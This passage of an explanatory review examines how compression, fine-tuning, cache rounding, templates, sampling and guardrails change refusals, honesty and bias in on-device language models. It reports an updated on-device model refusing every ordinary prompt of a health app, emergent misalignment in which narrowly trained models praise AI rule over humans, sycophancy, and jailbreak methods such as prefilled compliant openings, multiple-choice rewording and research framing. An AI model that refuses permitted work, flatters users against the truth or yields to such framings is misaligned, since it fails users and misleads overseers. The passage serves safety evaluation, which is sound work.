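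The two starting models may not have been instruction-tuned, as the paper describes them. Its links lead to "Llama-3.2-1B" and "Mistral-7B-v0.3", the names of the versions without post-training. If the researchers used those versions, the models had little safety training to lose. Training on Alpaca and Dolly may simply have taught them to follow instructions, including harmful ones, and training on their own answers would have taught them less about following instructions.

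The measure is also broad enough that it can count mild responses as compliance. When a user asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law, one fine-tuned Llama produced a mild remark about the economy, while a fine-tuned Mistral wrote a list of actual insults. The judge labeled both responses as compliance.

GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during or after the training. A vendor that downloads open weights and trains them on its own computers has to add any such measures itself.

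### Eighty runs with a goal

A year later, an overlapping group of researchers at Canada's National Research Council got a more reassuring result. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) objected that earlier studies had chosen their training settings almost arbitrarily. A real vendor would try several settings and keep the model that performs best at its task, so the researchers did the same.

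The researchers started from the post-trained versions of four models and fine-tuned each on five harmless datasets. Four of the datasets have answers that a program can check: GSM8K (grade-school math), Science10k (science questions with reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice science) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). The fifth was Alpaca. For every model and dataset, they tried adapters of rank 16 and 64, attached either to the query and value matrices alone or to all the main matrices. For Llama 3.1 8B, this meant training between 6.8 million and about 168 million weights. Each of the 80 runs made five passes over the data, and the researchers tested the model after every pass.

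The safety test had 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources, including the 440 from SORRY-Bench. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, labeled the replies. The table gives the percentage of replies it labeled harmful. For each fine-tuned model, the table uses the most accurate version.

| Model | Before | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
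| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Harm usually rose during the first one or two passes and then fell. Accuracy kept improving and was generally highest after the fifth pass, so a vendor who chose the most accurate version would usually get one saved after harm had fallen. Averaged over the adapter settings, only Llama 3.2 1B ended more harmful than it started. Both 8B models finished close to their starting level, and Qwen3 4B, which had started much worse than the others, became less harmful. The researchers don't know why safety recovers with further training.

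The gains in accuracy were large enough that a vendor would want them. Fine-tuning raised the score of Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, from 10 to 36 percent on the math problems and from 19 to 69 percent on ARC. It was also the only model that became less safe on average, but it is hard to tell whether size was the reason because no other model that small was tested.

The two alarming figures in the table, 48.7 and 35.8 percent, mostly reflect measurement error. Training on ARC teaches a model to answer with a single letter, and the Qwen models began to answer everything that way, including harmful requests. Llama Guard labeled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter such as "C" gives no help with a harmful request. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE" to a request for instructions on destroying evidence of a murder, and the judge labeled that unsafe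 too.

The same problem could make a model look safer than it is. Qwen3 4B fell to 5.2 percent after fine-tuning on BoolQ, perhaps only because it had stopped writing full answers and the judge accepted its one-word replies. Its safety improvements after fine-tuning on GSM8K and Science10k are more convincing, because those datasets train the model to write out its reasoning.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the fluency of replies alongside the safety score. They measure fluency with perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts the text poorly. They also suggest rewriting the safety prompts in the product's format. Yuheng Chen and others, whom they cite, found in 2026 that harmful requests reworded as multiple-choice questions can get past refusals. So a model that answers "C" to an open request for dangerous instructions might still pick the correct dangerous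 option from a list.

Even when replies are fluent, the conclusion can depend on the test. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 requests chosen for their clearly harmful purpose. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on Alpaca, Llama Guard flagged fewer replies as harmful after the fifth pass than after the first, while SORRY-Bench's own judge flagged more as compliant. A reply can comply with a request without containing anything dangerous, so both results may be correct.

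### Why the two Canadian studies disagree

Fraser's group found that harm rose or stayed high with more passes over the data, while Vishnubhotla's group found that it usually fell. The two groups used different judges and very different amounts of training, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Uncertainty over Fraser's starting models probably explains some of it too.

Fraser's models processed 64 examples per update and made about 1,100 updates over all five passes. On Alpaca, Vishnubhotla's models processed at most 16 examples per update and made at least about 800 updates in the first pass alone. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also ten times higher. Fraser's longest runs may therefore correspond to the early part of Vishnubhotla's, when harm was still rising. Extending Fraser's runs would be a simple way to check.

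If this explanation is right, a vendor who trains lightly to preserve the original model could stop at the worst point for safety. Training until task accuracy stops improving doesn't guarantee safety either, since Llama 3.2 1B lost safety that way. Budathoki's students, which had 2 to 3 billion weights, also lost safety after harmless training, including in the runs without a teacher. The evidence is less reassuring for models small enough to fit in a phone than for the 8B models.

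### Training a model that is already rounded

Vendors often fine-tune a model after it has been rounded, because the rounded model takes up less memory. In QLoRA, the most common method, the rounded weights *Ŵ* stay frozen while an adapter *BA* trains at higher precision, so the layer computes with *Ŵ* + *BA*. The adapter learns to do the vendor's task despite the rounding errors, but its training doesn't reward repairing refusals that the rounding damaged.

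In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le (2026) cites earlier findings that 4-bit QLoRA can substantially weaken safety. Le proposes a repair that projects the altered weights back toward safer directions. It is less clear how much of the damage comes from quantization, because in Chen's tests of Llama 2, QLoRA did almost as much damage at 8 bits as at 4.

Fraser's experiments suggest the same. All the open models in that study were loaded at 4 bits for training, including those that trained on their own answers and lost little safety, so rounding plus an adapter evidently isn't enough to cause a large loss without new content. Separating the causes properly would require training the same adapter on 16-bit and 4-bit copies of a model, then comparing both with the copies that had no adapter.

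Phones can now do this kind of training. Geyko and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters for SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion weights stored at 4 bits, on an iPhone 17 Pro. They wanted to personalize the model without sending the user's data to a server. They first merged an adapter for the general task into the model and rounded the result, then trained a second adapter on one person's history of product reviews. Training on a history of 405 reviews used about half a battery charge, while training on one of 987 drained a full battery before finishing.

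The adapters improved the model's personalization as much as adapters trained on a server did. The study is about cost and quality, but training on the phone also complicates safety testing. If a phone trains an adapter on its owner's messages, the result is a build that didn't exist when the vendor ran its tests. To reproduce that build, the vendor would have to collect the messages, giving up the privacy that was the reason for training on the phone.

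### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

Harmless training can weaken refusals, but training on a narrow set of bad examples can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then praised the idea of AI ruling over humans and gave dangerous advice to people who had asked harmless questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

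The same insecure code did not have this effect when the user in each training example asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. One interpretation is that the model learns what kind of assistant would give such answers, and deceiving a user implies a worse character than helping a teacher does.

Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and others also produced emergent misalignment in models as small as 0.5 billion weights by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce it in a 14-billion-weight model. The finding is relevant to devices, where models are small and vendors customize them with adapters.

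A vendor is unlikely to train on deliberately bad advice, but it might use old customer-service chats or forum posts without checking them. A health app could plausibly be trained by accident on thousands of confident but wrong answers. Refusal tests could miss the damage, because Betley's models still refused most direct requests for harmful help. The bad behavior appeared in answers to ordinary questions, so a vendor would need to ask such questions and read the answers.

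### A scam detector and a teddy bear

Some customized models have a job so narrow that refusals hardly matter. *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, October 2026) presents a scam detector that Google DeepMind developed with GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The detector uses small Gemma models that run on the phone, so private chats don't have to leave the phone. *GovTech Singapore and Google DeepMind detail on-device Gemma scam detector* (Daws, 2026) describes the model as fine-tuned.

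The Thai news site Post Today (2026) reports that the developers trained Gemma on the conversation patterns of local scammers, taken from scam reports that don't identify anyone. A simpler system first picks out risky messages, and Gemma then analyzes the conversation and warns the user if the other person is probably a scammer. The report says the app covers WhatsApp, Telegram and SMS. The app reads message notifications, according to *GovTech's new AntiScam Pango app analyses notifications to flag suspicious conversations* (Wong, 2026). Radar Digital's *AntiScam Pango* (2026) adds that the app is available first on Android and mainly recognizes English.

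Post Today dates the launch to 14 October, but CNA's headline that day, *GovTech and Google DeepMind developing real-time detection of AI scams on devices* (2026), described the detector as still in development. Wong called the app new on 4 November, so the later date is more likely.

An app that only shows scam warnings gives its user no obvious way to ask for bomb-making instructions, so the user might never notice if fine-tuning erased every refusal in the model. The failures that matter are missed scams and false alarms. Security is also a problem because the scammer writes the text that the model reads and could try to word it so that the model classifies it as harmless.

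Post Today gives the detector's accuracy as 89 percent without saying how the developers measured it. If the detector catches 89 percent of scams and clears 89 percent of honest conversations, 10,000 conversations containing 100 scams will produce 89 correct warnings and 1,089 false alarms, so only about one warning in 13 will be right. If half the conversations the first system passes along are scams, 89 percent of the warnings will be right at the same rates. For a product like this, how well the first system filters conversations matters far more than any refusal rate.

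A talking toy is at the other extreme, because a child can say anything to it. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published tests of several AI toys in its annual *Trouble in Toyland* report. Kumma, a teddy bear made by the company FoloToy, told the testers where to find knives and matches, explained how to light a match and discussed sexual fetishes in detail. Its safeguards tended to weaken as conversations got longer.

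Kumma ran by default on GPT-4o, a large model on OpenAI's servers, so this is a case of poor customization and provides no evidence about compression. The bear connected children to a model that OpenAI had built for general use, and whatever instructions and filters FoloToy had added were too weak for children. A small model inside the bear could have failed in the same way, and rounding or fine-tuning could have made the failures worse.

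OpenAI responded by suspending FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy stopped selling its toys, then put Kumma back on sale later that month after what it described as a safety review. OpenAI could cut off access because the model ran on its servers. If FoloToy had put an open model inside the bear, the model's developer could not have switched it off, and bears already sold would have kept talking until FoloToy changed their software.

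## Software around the weights: formats, caches, filters and updates

Two products with identical weights can refuse different requests because of the software around the model. This software puts the user's words into a set format before the model receives them, keeps intermediate results in memory, picks each token from the model's predictions, and may block the user's input or the model's output. A vendor or an update to the phone's operating system can change any of this without changing the weights.

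### The chat template

A chat template is a set format that uses special tokens to mark who is speaking. In Gemma 4's template, one marker opens a turn and names the speaker, and another closes it.

Developers use the chat template throughout post-training, so a model learns to refuse in conversations that contain the template's markers. Most of its pretraining text had no such markers. If an app leaves the template out, a harmful request looks more like a passage from a web page, where the text after a question is usually an answer. Some of the refusal training may still carry over, but the prompt no longer matches the format used in that training. Using another model family's template can cause a milder version of the same problem.

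NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf*, a guide from a developer of software for local models, explains that GGUF keeps the template in the same file as the weights, while other formats often spread such settings across several files. The person running the model can still override the template. Instructions for llama.cpp in the source code of Google's *Android Studio Quail 1* show how to pick a different built-in template or type in a new one. Llama 3.2's template also changes on its own because it includes the date, which Kaya had to hold constant so that runs on different days would be comparable.

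*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) reports that appending one character to the input could break the refusals of chat models with about 7 billion weights. The paper suggests that training on very specific templates may be the reason. Those models are old, and newer ones may tolerate more variation.

Whether the software leaves the model's turn empty matters even more. Some apps write the first few words of the reply, for instance to force a certain layout. Kaya's tests of Llama showed that a model complies far more often when it has to continue a compliant opening. In *Quantization Breaks the Format* (2026), a paper on on-device models, June Young Park, Seongwan Kim and Jaeho Lee studied this effect in GGUF builds. According to Kaya's summary, they wrote compliant openings into the model's turn and found that the failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest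 models. A vendor whose app supplies openings should therefore test the build with those openings in place, especially if the model is small and heavily rounded.

The program that does the arithmetic seems to matter much less. Kaya ran the same full-precision weights in two programs, the Mac software and llama.cpp, and gave both exactly the same tokens, so templates could not explain any difference. The rate of harmful replies differed by 2.5 points in Qwen 2.5 3B, and the compliance rate differed by 0.8 points in Llama 3.2 3B. Either gap could be due to chance. If the same weights refuse at clearly different rates in two programs, the first thing to check is how each program prepares the prompt.

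### The cache

Each layer of a model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token the model reads. When the model generates the next token, each layer compares a third list, the query, with all the earlier keys and uses the matches to set how much of each earlier value to mix in. Recomputing the keys and values for every new token would be slow, so the software stores them in the key-value cache, or KV cache.

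The cache grows with the conversation. For each token, each of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B stores 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value. At 2 bytes per number, that is 2 × 1,024 × 32 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token, or about 1 gigabyte for 8,000 tokens. The weights take up only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so on a phone the cache is an obvious thing to compress next. Developers usually compress it by rounding its numbers to fewer bits.

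In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) measured how rounding only the cache affects refusals in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, which they left at 16 bits. Of the 1,894 prompts in their five test sets, 541 test whether a model follows formatting instructions and are unrelated to harm. A judge model, WildGuard, labeled the replies and agreed with human labels on 94 percent of a sample of 200.

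The main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance. The table shows results for six of the models on 520 harmful requests, and their perplexity on ordinary text (higher is worse).

| Model | Perplexity, 16 → 4 bits | Refusal rate, 16 → 4 bits (%) | Refusals lost at 4 bits (%) | Refusals lost at 3 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.73 → 7.85 | 99.0 → 98.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
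| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.43 → 7.18 | 93.1 → 94.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 5.54 → 6.60 | 96.9 → 93.5 | 4.8 | 43.7 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 5.30 → 5.45 | 91.9 → 88.5 | 5.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.22 → 5.37 | 63.1 → 61.9 | 15.2 | 17.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.52 → 44,985 | 99.0 → 10.0 | 90.3 | 80.6 |

Mistral 7B's overall refusal rate hardly changed with a 4-bit cache, though Xu and colleagues present it as the clearest case of a silent failure because it lost 15.2 percent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. The percentages imply that the original refused 328 of the 520 requests. The 4-bit cache turned 50 of those refusals into compliance and 44 other replies into refusals. The net loss was 6 refusals, a paired shift of −1.2 points, while 18 percent of replies changed label (the label churn). The 50 new harmful answers are a reason to distrust any list of requests that the original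 model was known to refuse, but they don't show that Mistral became much more willing to help with harm.

Qwen 2.5 7B did collapse, but not silently, because its perplexity was near 45,000. The same judge found that it refused 97.2 percent of harmless requests at 4 bits, up from 4.8 percent. A model labeled as complying with most harmful requests and refusing nearly all harmless ones is probably too broken for either label to mean much.

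Other models provide better evidence that perplexity is an unreliable guide to whether a model has lost refusals. Yi's refusal rate fell by 3.4 points at 4 bits, although its perplexity, like Mistral's, rose by only 3 percent. With a 3-bit cache, Llama's perplexity rose nearly fivefold, yet it refused 96.3 percent of harmful requests, more than before. It also refused 30.4 percent of harmless ones, up from 7.6 percent.

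No bit width was safe for every model. Gemma's refusals remained largely intact until 2 bits, where it lost 91.8 percent of them. Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest model and the closest in size to what a phone would run, changed little at 4 bits but lost nearly half its refusals at 3. Adding up to 8,192 tokens of filler text before the request did not consistently weaken refusals further, but the researchers tested this on only two models.

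Part of the explanation is that a few channels (positions in each key) hold much larger numbers than the rest. Suppose most channels hold values between −1 and 1, but one reaches 30. If they all share one 4-bit scale, its 15 steps have to cover a range of 31, so each step is about 2.07 wide and every value between −1 and 1 rounds to 0. If an ordinary channel has its own scale, each step is 2/15, or about 0.13, wide. The average squared error is proportional to the square of the step width, so it falls by more than 99 percent (1 − (2/31)²). Separate scales would therefore help preserve refusal much more if it depends on ordinary channels than if it depends on the channels with large values.

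In Gemma, a separate scale for every 64 channels cut the loss at 2 bits from 91.8 to 2.7 percent. The same change barely helped Qwen, whose loss at 4 bits was still 88.2 percent. Qwen's weak point was its first layer. Rounding only that layer's cache to 3 bits turned 69 percent of refusals into compliance on a smaller test set, and keeping the first two layers at 16 bits cut the 4-bit loss from 90.3 to 1.9 percent. Xu's group proposes choosing a repair with a 20-prompt test that compares shared with separate scales at the most sensitive layer. The test is a rough guide, since DeepSeek 7B had one of the higher scores but recovered only 22 percent of its lost refusals at 2 bits with a cache format that uses a separate scale for each key channel.

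Cache formats with the same number of bits can also differ in how much they weaken refusals. Xu's group ran Qwen 2.5 7B in vLLM, a popular program for servers, with two 8-bit floating-point cache formats. On 100 harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 99 percent to 93 percent with one format and 69 percent with the other. The second format uses more of its 8 bits for range and fewer for precision. In the simulated version with evenly spaced 8-bit codes, Qwen lost only 0.2 percent of its refusals. Xu and colleagues call cache rounding a production default in server software. They kept the weights at 16 bits, so their results don't cover a phone that rounds both the weights and the cache, where the two errors could add up or partly cancel.

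### Temperature

After the model has scored every possible next token, the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If token *i* has the score *zᵢ*, its probability is proportional to exp(*zᵢ*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

Suppose a model can open its reply only by refusing or complying, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so the chance of compliance falls to 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2 percent. At a temperature of zero, the model never complies. A user who asks ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one compliant opening at temperature 1 and a 12 percent chance at 0.5. But if compliance were the more likely opening, lowering the temperature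 would make it more common.

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) examines whether quantization and random sampling worsen each other's effects on safety. Prasad and Pal tested nine models at full precision, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, each at six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies from the resulting 161 combinations.

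Rounding did little harm in most cases. At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model before rounding, where the rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent. Geyko's group customized the same model on an iPhone, also at 4 bits, although a different rounding method might not cause the same increase. The AWQ results were generally mild, in contrast to the collapses in Kadadekar's AWQ builds.

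Temperature mainly made decisions less stable. In vulnerable models, Prasad and Pal's measure of instability reached 53.0 percent at a temperature of 1, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. The two settings did not systematically compound each other's harm. An index that is positive when their combined harm exceeds the sum of their separate effects ranged from −0.195 to +0.045.

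Larsen found similar instability in *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which gave 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the prompts got a refusal under some combinations and compliance under others. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with mixed results rose from 5.1 percent at temperature 0 to 23.6 percent at temperature 1. The 5.1 percent is odd because the seed shouldn't matter at temperature 0. Small differences in how the computer grouped its calculations or an inconsistent judge could explain it. Compliance was lowest, 3.0 percent, at temperature 1, but Larsen warns that the replies may have become less coherent.

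Lowering the temperature does not reliably make a model safer. Fraser and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at 0, while their Mistral models showed no clear difference. Chen and colleagues describe a request that Llama 2 refused at its default temperature of 0.9 but answered at 0.7. That one case could be chance, but it illustrates how testing a single reply per request, at a temperature the product doesn't use, can mislead a tester. If an app samples at 0.7, testers should sample several replies to each request at 0.7.

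### Apple's two layers

Some products also check the text itself. Apple trained the model in its Foundation Models framework to be cautious with sensitive subjects, and separate guardrails scan both the prompt and the reply for content such as violence or self-harm. If the guardrails flag either one, the app gets an error instead of an answer. An app built on an open model lacks this separate check unless the vendor adds a guard model.

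Apple has published no refusal rates, so outside tests are especially useful. CyCraft's *A First Look* reports a test that the Taiwanese security company ran in June 2025 on the first beta of macOS 26. The company gave 2,280 jailbreak prompts to Apple's model and several others of roughly similar size, and scored how well each model resisted them. Apple's model scored 99.5 percent, DeepSeek's small reasoning model based on Qwen3 scored 98.6, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano 95.7 and Llama 3.2 3B 92.9.

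The 99.5 percent score measures the whole system and is weak evidence about the model's own refusals. CyCraft gave full marks whenever the guardrails intervened, and they blocked most of the attacks before the model produced anything. Compression could have removed many of the model's refusals without changing this score much. The prompts also seem to have been easy. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45 percent of Kaya's jailbreaks, though that test used a different judge and scoring method.

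Apple's system did less well when the attack was harder to recognize. CyCraft wrote safety rules into the system prompt and tried to override them with 196 user messages. Apple's system resisted 70.4 percent of the messages, and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights resisted 69.5 percent, a difference of about two messages. Putting key words of the rules in capital letters, as Apple recommends, raised the share Apple's system resisted to 76.0 percent, or about 11 more messages.

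In a third test, an attacking model started from 50 harmful requests and kept rewording them in response to Apple's answers. Most attempts failed, but 13 ended in technically detailed replies that CyCraft thought an attacker could use. The successful versions presented the request as research or a simulation. A filter that looks for openly dangerous content will find little in such requests, so the outcome depends more on the model. All of these results apply to a 2025 beta. CyCraft tested only attacks, so it didn't measure how often the guardrails blocked harmless requests.

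### When an update changes the model

Apple's on-device model is part of the operating system, so an app can get a new model without its developer changing anything. In *Foundation Models*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the maker of a health app reports that the model refused every prompt after an update to the second beta of iOS 27. The app, which writes short summaries of users' own glucose and menstrual cycle data, had worked reliably on iOS 26 since early 2026. The developer used the same device, code and prompts, and saw the failure in two features built differently.

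The errors seemed to come from the first of Apple's two layers. The app received a message that the model had refused to answer, which is different from the guardrail error, and switching to a more permissive guardrail setting did not stop the errors. The developer suspected that the new model had become too sensitive to medical terms, such as "progesterone" and "diabetes" in the app's instructions.

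This is one developer's account of unfinished software. A reply in the thread describes similar trouble with a journaling app that still worked on iOS 26, but it is weak confirmation at best, because it begins with "You could reply with:", which suggests that someone pasted in a chatbot's draft. The thread contains no answer from Apple and no report on the finished version, released in September, so it doesn't show whether Apple fixed the problem.

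Still, the account shows how little an app maker controls. The developer could reword the prompts, loosen the guardrails and file a bug report, and had tried the last two, but could not change the model's training. Tests on iOS 26 also did not show how the new model would behave. A vendor that ships an open model inside its own app avoids this kind of unexpected change, because the weights stay the same until the vendor replaces them, but it has to deliver any safety fix itself.

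The health app's developer noticed the change because a feature stopped working and the software returned an error. If an update had instead made the model answer requests it used to refuse, the app would have kept running without an error.

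## Honesty and bias in compressed models

An app also gives no error when its model invents a fact. Refusal tests won't reveal this either, because they only show how a model responds to harmful requests. A model can refuse all of them and still describe a pregnant job applicant as unfit for work when nothing in the text suggests it.

Compression could cause three separate failures. The model may lose information, so that it gives wrong answers and cannot identify them as wrong. It may state a falsehood that it would correctly label as false if asked directly. Or it may produce, unprompted, a stereotype, which is an assumption about a person based on a group they belong to.

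Testers use exams to measure how much knowledge a model has lost. To find falsehoods it states despite being able to recognize them, they check whether it answers correctly in one situation and wrongly in another, such as after a user objects. To test for stereotypes, they ask the model multiple-choice questions about people, or let it write freely and have a judge read the result.

### Telling true from false

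Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, asked models to label statements as true or false, such as ones about which country a city is in. They also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For its open-ended version, GPT-4o rated whether each answer was true and whether it was informative, because a model can be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment". The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent.

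| Build | Bits | Plain statements labeled correctly | Negated statements labeled correctly | TruthfulQA: true | TruthfulQA: informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 97.2 | 93.2 | 60.1 | 27.5 |
| AWQ | 4 | 95.1 | 91.8 | 59.6 | 23.3 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 96.8 | 93.4 | 59.2 | 23.7 |
| AQLM, one large table | 2 | 85.1 | 92.0 | 59.7 | 44.2 |
| AQLM, two small tables | 2 | 68.5 | 49.4 | 56.2 | 29.1 |

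Rounding to 4 bits changed little here or in most of the other models. The main exception was Qwen 2.5 14B with AWQ, whose accuracy on pairs of statements joined by "and" fell from 91.8 to 73.7 percent, while the GPTQ build scored 93.4 percent.

At 2 bits, the result depended on how the build stored its patterns of weights. The version with two small tables labeled negated statements correctly 49.4 percent of the time, no better than chance. The paper's text attributes this score to the other 2-bit build, but both of its results tables list it under this one. A model that is guessing has lost the ability to label these statements, so its errors are not evidence of dishonesty.

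On TruthfulQA, the better 2-bit build was more likely than the original to answer questions but worse at recognizing the right answer. It gave true answers about as often as the original and informative ones far more often, which could be misread as an improvement. When it had to pick the one true answer from a list, its accuracy was 31.9 percent, down from 38.6 percent for the original.

Fu's group also tested deception by adding instructions such as "You are a dishonest assistant that always lies," which often made the models label true statements false. To find out whether the models still represented the difference, the researchers trained a simple classifier to separate true statements from false ones using only the models' activations, then tested it on topics it hadn't been trained on. In the later layers, its accuracy was close to 100 percent for both the original Llama and its 4-bit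 AWQ build, even when the prompt told the model to lie.

The paper describes quantized models as very susceptible to misleading prompts, but the full-precision models followed them too, so the experiment doesn't show that compression makes a model more deceptive. It does show that a 4-bit model can still carry the information needed to answer correctly while following an instruction to answer wrongly. A classifier's success doesn't prove that the model uses that information when it replies.

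### Giving in to the user

In ordinary use, more people tell a model that it is wrong than tell it to lie. Sycophancy is the tendency to abandon a correct answer to agree with the user. To separate sycophancy from ignorance, *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy* keeps only the questions that the model first answers correctly, then counts how many of those answers change under pressure.

*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) did not test compression, but it found that a Qwen model changed 64 percent of its correct TruthfulQA answers in English, its most accurate language, and only 10 percent in Japanese, its least accurate. This shows why a comparison of two builds should use only questions that both answered correctly. Otherwise, a build that has lost knowledge will be tested on a different set of questions.

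Von Rad and colleagues included sycophancy in their broad comparison of compression methods. Their truthfulness score averages results on sycophancy, hallucination and two kinds of misinformation, one drawn from the model's own knowledge and one from outside text. The table gives the percentage of the original model's score that each compressed version kept.

| Original model | Method | Knowledge | Following instructions | Truthfulness |
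|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AWQ, 4 bits | 99.8 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPTQ, 4 bits | 99.9 | 89.4 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 97.2 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Minitron, fewer layers | 92.3 | 49.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Minitron, narrower layers | 95.1 | 44.7 | 54.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | AWQ, 4 bits | 99.0 | 100.0 | 92.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GPTQ, 4 bits | 99.1 | 91.1 | 94.4 |
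| Qwen 2.5 7B | SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 99.5 | 95.6 | 95.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Low-Rank Clone | 91.9 | 91.1 | 96.2 |

The quantized builds lost at most 3 percent of their knowledge scores but 5 to 9 percent of their truthfulness scores. Part of that gap may come from the test format, since the knowledge tests are multiple-choice, while the truthfulness tests have models write their own answers, which gives them more chances to make mistakes.

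The two Minitron models lost far more. The narrower one kept more knowledge than the one with fewer layers, yet it scored much lower on truthfulness. Both had become much worse at following instructions, which may explain some of their errors. Low-Rank Clone kept more truthfulness than any of the quantized Qwen builds but had lost the most safety, so its good result on honesty did not predict its refusals.

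These scores are more reliable than the study's doubtful jailbreak ratings. People checked 60 of GPT-4o's truthfulness labels and agreed with 58. But an average of four tests can't show whether a build became more sycophantic or hallucinated more.

### When the right answer is "unknown"

The most common test of stereotypes is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. A typical item describes a man and a woman at an engineering event and asks which is the engineer. If the text doesn't say, the correct choice is "unknown", and choosing the man suggests a stereotype. In other versions the text identifies the engineer, so "unknown" is wrong.

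Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, gave 12,148 of the ambiguous items to three models at five levels of precision, five times each. They counted the items on which the full-precision model never chose the stereotype but the rounded build did at least once.

| Model | 8 bits (%) | 6 bits (%) | 4 bits (%) | 3 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
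| Mistral 7B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 17.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 21.1 |

This count covers changes in only one direction. The 3-bit builds also changed in the other direction, choosing the stereotype only 71 percent of the time on items where the original always chose it. The overall rates, which reflect changes in both directions, are a better guide. Averaged over the three models, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4 percent at full precision to 63.1 percent at 3 bits, and the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5 percent to 24.2 percent.

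In Rath and Maliakkal's averages, the 13 points lost from "unknown" split almost evenly between the two people in each question, as they would if the models had started guessing. Each question has three options, so the share of answers that went against the stereotype by choosing the other person must have risen from 6.1 to 12.7 percent. Wrong guesses still harm the person picked. Rath and Maliakkal conclude instead that the models fall back on stereotypes from their pretraining data, and the averages may hide a real lean of this kind in one model, since Mistral chose the stereotype more often than chance at 3 bits.

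The paper also says that ordinary quality measures miss these changes. Its abstract says perplexity rose by less than 3 percent at 4 bits for all three models, but its table gives increases of 2.8, 4.0 and 10.5 percent. At 3 bits, perplexity rose by between 10 and 83 percent, which a vendor would notice. However, Qwen's perplexity rose more than Mistral's, even though far fewer of Qwen's answers changed.

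Smaller models can shift in the opposite direction. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) compared 50 rounded builds of ten models with their originals, using both kinds of BBQ item. The models had 135 million to 12 billion weights. Twenty-six builds gave fewer biased answers than their originals, but 20 of those also chose "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer. The most extreme case was an 8-bit build of SmolLM2-1.7B that also rounded activations. Its biased answers fell by 15.1 points and its unjustified "unknown" answers rose by 16.0, while its accuracy fell only from 43.3 to 42.9 percent.

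The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Paxton and colleagues used five versions of the same instructions, and only 14 of the 50 builds shifted their rate of biased answers in the same direction under all five. A vendor who tests a build with one prompt could easily report less bias when another prompt would have shown more.

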